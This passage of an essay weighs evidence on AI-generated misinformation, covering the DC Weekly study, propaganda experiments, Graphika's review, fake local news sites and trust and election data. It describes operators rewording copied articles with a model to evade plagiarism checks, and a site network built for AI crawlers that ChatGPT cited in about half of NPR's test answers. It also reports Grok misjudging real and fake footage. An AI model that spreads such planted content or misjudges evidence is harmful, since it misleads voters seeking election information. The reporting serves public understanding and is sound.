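Wack and colleagues also found a wider range of topics. They used a statistical method that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. They then calculated the entropy of that mix,

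H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the article given to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the topics become more numerous and more even. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45. This is an increase of just over half, though the paper calls it almost double. It also measures variety within each article, so a site that ran one pure football story and one pure tax story would score zero however varied its front page was.

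The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. Before the switch, DC Weekly relied on a few outlets that already had the slant it wanted. Afterwards, it could take a report from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media, then use the model to add the slant. Coverage of crime, guns and international affairs increased, and the increase for crime and guns remained after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

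To find out whether quality had suffered, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Readers rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible the site seemed. Readers of both sets agreed with the claims much more than people who hadn't read the articles. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and the site's credibility did not change. DC Weekly had stolen the older articles from professional partisan writers, so the model had roughly matched their work.

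The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out other changes at the site at the same time. The operators might have hired staff or received more money that September, and the new sources might have changed the mix of topics by chance. A study of one outlet and one switch cannot fully separate these explanations, though the leaked instructions make it hard to believe that AI contributed nothing.

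Oddly, the study also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. DC Weekly's text was already almost free, because the site copied articles. AI let the operators control the slant and change the wording so that a search engine could no longer trace it to its source, which defeats the plagiarism check Bengani had recommended. The machine-written articles served mainly to make the site look real. The study does not attribute the yacht story to a model, and the story spread because people, some of them in Congress, passed it on.

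### Persuasive text and missing readers

An earlier experiment suggested that machine-written propaganda could persuade people. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. They took six articles from covert campaigns originating in Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, then had it write three versions.

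Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's. When the researchers improved the instructions and counted only the best of GPT-3's three versions, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals.

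GPT-3 is now obsolete, and current models write far better. The more lasting limitation is the study's design, which the DC Weekly survey shares. Participants in both studies had agreed to read the text and gave their opinions in the same session. Neither study tested the step that Narayanan and Kapoor considered hard, which is getting the text to readers in the first place.

Graphika, a company that investigates online campaigns, reviewed nine operations that used AI, most of them linked to Russia or China, in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025). The operations were producing more content, and faster, but it was often poor, with broken grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and prompts left in headlines. Few genuine users liked, shared or commented on it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found no convincing evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale campaign that used AI to tailor its messages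 to individuals, the danger that most worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

This result warrants caution for two reasons. Investigators can review only the operations that somebody has caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch, so Salganik's question from 2023 still applies. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of reach. Shadow Play, one network in the report, collected 120 million views on YouTube with hardly any real comments. Some of those views may be automated, but people also watch videos without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy record minimal engagement for CopyCop but cite a French government agency that says the operation has very high visibility. Most of its articles may well have gone unread while a few spread widely, as the yacht story did.

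### ChatGPT as a new route to readers

American political groups also need readers for their imitation newspapers. The Tow Center's early research on pink slime concerned mostly conservative networks, but Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) found at least 51 imitation local sites set up by Democratic operatives, also before ChatGPT. Candidates then cited the sites in their own advertising. CJR (2024) reported on a similar site that promoted Democrats in lower-profile races, and found signs of ties to a liberal group with undisclosed donors that was targeting the same districts. In 2026 the conservative group One Nation ran at least six such sites in states with important Senate races, according to News From The States. It used a tool for generating dummy content to make one site look older than it was. The sites were easy enough to make, but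 One Nation had to buy advertisements on Meta's platforms to attract readers, and reporters identified the network through those advertisements.

A chatbot that searches the web may give propagandists free attention. On 30 October 2026, four days before the midterm elections, the American broadcaster NPR reported that ChatGPT had repeatedly cited sites posing as local news that promoted Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), the security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 linked websites that promoted mostly Democrats. Ten of them looked like local news outlets, and each promoted one candidate in a competitive House race. The *Kalamazoo Beacon*, for instance, had published 16 stories, all about the Michigan Democrat Sean McCann.

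Someone had set up all 37 sites on 15 September and registered all but one within eight minutes. NPR could not find out who it was. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement.

No one has established that AI wrote the articles. VisionHeight suspected it because they appeared in large batches in September and October, but Timpone's network had published in bulk without a chatbot. As in his network, much of the content may not be false, since most of the sites are openly partisan and link to sources such as congressional voting records.

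The operator had clearly designed the sites for machines to read. The sites permitted a long list of AI companies' crawlers to collect their pages and presented many articles as questions and answers. Each site also had a plain-text index of a kind that few ordinary websites provide.

NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 of its answers, about half. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan and linked to the *Beacon*. Gemini never cited the network and declined seven questions. Google search did not show the sites on its first page, and its AI summaries did not mention them.

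NPR asked each question only once, and about races the network covered, so the result does not mean that half of ChatGPT's election answers rely on fake newspapers. Google had also ranked at least one of the sites on its first page in early October, above the election reference site Ballotpedia, before it found a policy violation and acted. The comparison still shows that an AI company can keep such sites out of its answers.

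This complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which assumes that finding readers stays hard. The *Beacon* was five weeks old, had 16 articles, and needed no following of its own. Few outlets write about one candidate's position on the cost of living in one district, so a page written to answer that question probably faces little competition. The reader has also asked for the answer, unlike someone who scrolls past a post. *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (Javaid, 2026) reports that some Americans used chatbots that autumn to research their ballots and even to decide how to vote.

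It is unknown how many of them saw an answer based on the network, because NPR tested ChatGPT's responses itself and had no access to real users' questions. Patrick Warren, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that disguised advertising was nothing new. OpenAI said it acts to improve ChatGPT's responses when people report problems. After OpenAI replied, NPR ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon* every time.

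## Whether more falsehood drowns out the truth and wears down trust

The main objection to Bell's fourth premise, that sheer volume confuses and exhausts readers, came from Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in October 2023. Their article *Misinformation reloaded?* cites Bell for the claim that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation and so help people flood the public with it. The three agree that AI makes misinformation easier to produce, but doubt that people will consume much more of it as a result.

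A false article has no effect until somebody sees it, and people have limited attention. Producing more misinformation would therefore matter only if it were scarce or if readers wanted more than they could find. Neither seems to be true, because misinformation is already abundant and rarely behind a paywall, and much of it goes unnoticed.

On their account, demand limits how much misinformation people consume. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they look for it because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Conspiracy theories, for example, are about equally easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. Most other people get their news from a handful of large outlets and would hardly notice a change in the quality or number of fakes.

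AI can also benefit reliable news, since the same tools help reporters. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that, because misinformation is so rare compared with reliable content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. The estimate concerns appeal to readers and does not directly measure the number of articles.

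They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they cannot rule out a larger effect elsewhere.

### A reader of 100 articles

How many false articles people read depends greatly on whether demand or supply sets the limit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone reads 100 news articles a month, 2 of them false, and the supply of false articles then doubles while the supply of true ones stays the same.

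If demand limits how many false articles the reader reads, the number stays at two. Any new one the reader picks replaces an old one, and the owners of fake sites take readers from each other.

If supply sets the limit, the reader sees false and true articles in the proportion they circulate, now 4 false for every 98 true. Someone who reads 100 articles would then see about 3.9 false ones and 96.1 true ones. That is nearly twice as much falsehood as before, but it hardly drowns out the truth. The supply of false articles would have to grow 49-fold from its original level to make up half of what this person reads.

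The same numbers help explain the estimate of 20 to 100. If reliable news becomes 1% more appealing, the reader reads about one more true article a month. Misinformation would have to become 49% more appealing to add one more false article, so the ratio for this reader is 49.

However, this test of harm is demanding because it requires the extra false articles to outnumber the extra true ones. The false share of the reader's news rises whenever misinformation grows by a larger percentage than reliable news, for instance 2% against 1%. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) assume that cheaper high-quality content will benefit producers of misinformation proportionally more than reliable publishers, since a newspaper risks its reputation when it uses AI and a fabricator has little reputation to lose. This assumption comes close to Bell's third premise.

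Readers probably fall between these two cases. Demand matters most for people who go straight to a newspaper's website, because they choose what to read. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a little-known candidate depends on whatever pages exist, as NPR's test of the *Kalamazoo Beacon* suggested. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available, but even there they see no reason for it to do better than other content.

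### Exhaustion without belief

Bell wrote that readers would be confused and exhausted, which can happen even if they never believe or open the fakes. A person who scrolls past a dozen doubtful headlines and stops trying to work out which are true has suffered the harm she describes, but counting the false articles people read would not capture it. The 2023 objection is mostly about how much misinformation people consume and whether it persuades them, so it only partly answers this version of her argument. Limited attention may even support her case, since readers who spend time checking whether one article is genuine have less time to read others.

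Simon and Altay answer the flooding argument more directly. They grant that AI could degrade public debate without changing anyone's vote, but think this would be a serious worry only where people don't know whom to trust and can't control what they see. Surveys in many countries show that people still often turn to mainstream outlets, even when they say they don't trust the news much. Simon and Altay ask why fakes from unknown sources should confuse anyone if those outlets use AI responsibly.

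Fakes can also reach readers through real outlets. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the stories were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. The number of stories was small, but relying on a familiar local paper, a sensible habit, would not have protected readers from them.

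Some evidence suggests that people make the kind of mistake Bell's argument would predict. An analysis that Simon and Altay cite, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. The analysis does not link that scepticism to AI or to the volume of fakes, and people may always have been too sceptical.

A YouGov poll of British adults in March 2026 comes closer to measuring exhaustion. According to Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), 80% were concerned about political misinformation, and only 3% found it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one. Of those concerned, 48% said misinformation had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year, and 27% (about 22% of all adults) said it had affected how likely they were to vote.

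More than a fifth of adults said misinformation made them less inclined to vote, but this is limited evidence for Bell's warning. People are unreliable judges of why they feel or act as they do, and the questions covered misinformation of every kind, including politicians' own claims. If the answers were accurate, Bell would have been right about something important. Nobody appears to have measured whether a larger volume of machine-written text tires readers out.

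### The 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many commentators had predicted that AI would disrupt them. Simon and Altay collected figures on how much of the misinformation involved AI.

| Place or platform | Material examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India, on WhatsApp | 1,858 viral messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
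| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 across the French and European elections combined. Old methods such as pictures taken out of context were far more common. The Indian and Bangladeshi figures also partly fill the gap that Simon and his colleagues admitted in 2023.

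Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections, but not subtler ones. They argue that if AI had swayed many voters, it would have left traces such as gaps between polls and results.

This is a good answer to people who predicted stolen elections, but Bell made no such prediction. A flood of falsehoods that tired out supporters of both parties equally would leave the result unchanged. It might still affect turnout, how many people avoid the news, or how much they know about the candidates.

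The counts bear on her argument more directly, because a flood of AI fakes should have made up more than 1% or 2% of what fact-checkers saw. But the counts probably miss a lot of AI-written text, which was Bell's main subject. Fact-checkers can often recognise an AI-generated picture, but they usually can't tell whether ChatGPT helped write a false claim.

Simon and Altay review an experiment that is more relevant to exhaustion than the election results are. Researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. This had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, whether they took part, or whether they thought the election was legitimate. If a flood of political messages wears people out, removing some of them might have brought some relief. But these were ordinary advertisements from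 before ChatGPT, and the participants still saw plenty of other political material.

### How common AI fakes have become

The largest count from social media, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025), covers 91,452 misleading posts on X between January 2023 and January 2025. All of them carried a Community Note, a correction that users write and X displays once people with differing views have rated it helpful. A language model read the notes and identified 4,577 of the posts, about 5%, as containing AI-generated content.

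The researchers found that the AI posts received about 10% more views and 34% more likes than the others, after allowing for differences such as the author's number of followers. The AI posts were also more often entertainment (30% against 17%) and slightly less believable. This partly fits Bell's warning, since material can take up attention without persuading anybody. But a funny fake picture of a celebrity probably takes more attention from other entertainment than from the news.

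The 5% figure may be too low. Research assistants who checked a sample of 400 posts thought 22% of those classed as free of AI did contain it, but they often disagreed with each other, so their judgement doesn't settle the matter. The study also provides little evidence about written falsehoods, because about 93% of the AI posts contained a picture or video, and most of the rest linked to AI content elsewhere or reposted it.

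More recent figures from Full Fact suggest rapid growth. The charity's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that its fact-checkers suspected AI in four of the fact checks they published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though the charity warns that this is not a rigorous measurement. Its *What’s the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked by October 2026.

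Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they may have become better at recognising AI or more interested in it. But a rise to nearly a quarter is too large to ignore, and it makes the reassuring percentages from 2024 a poor guide to 2026.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people across the country saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantially false or misleading impression. But only 46, or 41%, had substantial potential to contribute to a specific harm such as financial loss, damage to health or social unrest, while the other 66 had little or none.

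The researchers assessed what the items could do and did not follow up the people who saw them. The sample was also not representative. The 66 apparently harmless items are hard to classify for Bell's argument. None would do much damage alone, but she was worried about such material accumulating, and a method that judges mostly item by item may miss that. The study does allow for repeated exposure to similar claims, though it estimates the effect rather than measuring it.

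### The 2026 midterms

Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned that the absence of an AI catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". Campaigns used AI much more in the American midterms of November 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has reason to make American elections look chaotic, but the count comes from the Wesleyan project, which considered it almost certainly too low.

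Some of the advertisements were plainly deceptive, including one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Most content farms struggle to find an audience, which protects people from them, but it offers little protection from material that campaigns pay to put in front of voters. Persuading those voters is still hard. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections.

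Chatbots may have helped some voters. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. Ahmed, who worked on the study, adds that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. A voter who asked about a fake photograph of a voting machine could therefore get bad advice.

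There is no good estimate yet of how all this affected voters. After the election, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective the technology was. AI-made political material became much more common, according to the advertising figures, but nobody has yet shown that it left voters more confused or less willing to take part.

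### Trust in the news

If floods of falsehood wear people down, one might expect trust in the news to fall. It has fallen a long way in the United States, but the decline began decades before ChatGPT. Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, reports that in Gallup's surveys from 1997 to 2026, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media peaked at 55% in 1998 and 1999 and had fallen to 33% by 2026. Simon and Altay also describe a long decline in trust in news media and institutions internationally.

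*U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) reports that trust has risen slightly from its record low in 2025, mainly because Republicans' trust increased sharply. Democrats' trust fell from 76% in 2018 to 50% in 2026. AI-generated fakes became more common for supporters of both parties over these years, so they can't easily explain why the two groups moved in different directions, and politics is a more likely cause.

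None of this rules out the possibility that AI has damaged trust. If AI fakes lowered everyone's trust by 3 points in a year when political events raised the average by 5, Gallup would record a 2-point rise, which would hide the damage. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know what trust would have been without it, and they have no similar country without chatbots for comparison.

The decline also extends beyond the news. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that Americans' average confidence in their national institutions has been below 30% for five years in a row. That run began in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. People who are losing faith in institutions generally may distrust newspapers for reasons unrelated to fake articles.

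Experiments can give better evidence, because researchers decide who sees the fakes and can compare them with people who don't. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who saw deepfakes rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them that the material was fake. Participants also became less confident that they could distinguish real from fake, whether they had seen real or fake material. This experiment is the best support for the idea that fakes damage trust in honest reporting. But it tested deepfakes, which Bell considered the lesser danger, and it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether machine-written articles have the same effect.

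Simon and Altay suggest that people may respond to fakes by relying more on sources they already trust. They cite a 2024 study by Emily Thorson that offers some support for this, although it tested alarming news coverage of misinformation rather than the fakes themselves. The coverage mostly presented misinformation as a social media problem, and people who saw it trusted news on social media less and print news more.

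These effects could occur together, since a reader might trust every outlet a little less and still go more often to the one that seems safest. A single survey question about "the mass media" would measure only the loss of trust. Some of that loss may be healthy, because suspicion of unfamiliar websites helps protect people against content farms, but readers who stop believing a careful local paper lose a valuable source of news.

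### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, people can also benefit by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend, and a politician can gain it without making any deepfakes. Bell thought deepfakes were easy to debunk, but debunking one recording doesn't show that another is genuine.

Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that limited evidence suggests the tactic can work, but point out that it is older than generative AI. By 2017, Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which he boasted about groping women. In their view, whether people accept such a denial depends mostly on partisanship and on whether they already trust the speaker. Simon and Altay add that no systematic research has shown that the excuse "it's just AI" has changed a major political story.

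Committed supporters probably need little help to believe a denial. People without strong loyalties may be more affected, because the excuse that real evidence is fake becomes more plausible as fakes become more common and harder to recognise. Chatbots can also discredit real evidence even when nobody is lying. Full Fact reports that in September 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly told users that a police video of a London rally dated from 2020. Two months later, Grok and Google's AI summaries made the opposite mistake, accepting fake images of a train attack as real.

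### Whether warnings lower trust

Critics of the alarm over AI think warnings like Bell's can cause some of the damage they predict. People who constantly hear that AI fakes are everywhere may begin to doubt accurate reporting or suspect that an election was rigged, even if they have never seen a fake. *Misinformation reloaded?* cites research suggesting that excessive warnings can reduce trust in accurate news.

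Worry about AI misinformation is widespread. Cooke (2026) reports that before Britain's local and devolved elections in May 2026, 42% of people polled by the think tank Demos were worried that deepfakes of politicians would affect the vote, while 23% were not. Simon and Altay cite an American study of the 2024 election in which four in five people had some concern about AI misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. The news may have made them worry, or they may have followed it because they were already worried.

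Thorson's experiment suggests that the effect depends on what people are warned to distrust. A warning that any article might be fake gives readers no way to tell good journalism from bad. Bell's warning is more specific. She names fake local papers and explains who pays for them, which gives readers a reason to check who owns a site.

Simon and Altay expect alarm about AI to contribute little to declining trust compared with other causes. They concede that the warnings may have done some good by making companies, governments and journalists more vigilant, and that overreacting to AI may do less harm on average than underreacting. If that vigilance kept some fakes from readers in 2024, the warnings are partly why that year's elections were quiet, which makes those elections weaker evidence that the warnings were wrong.
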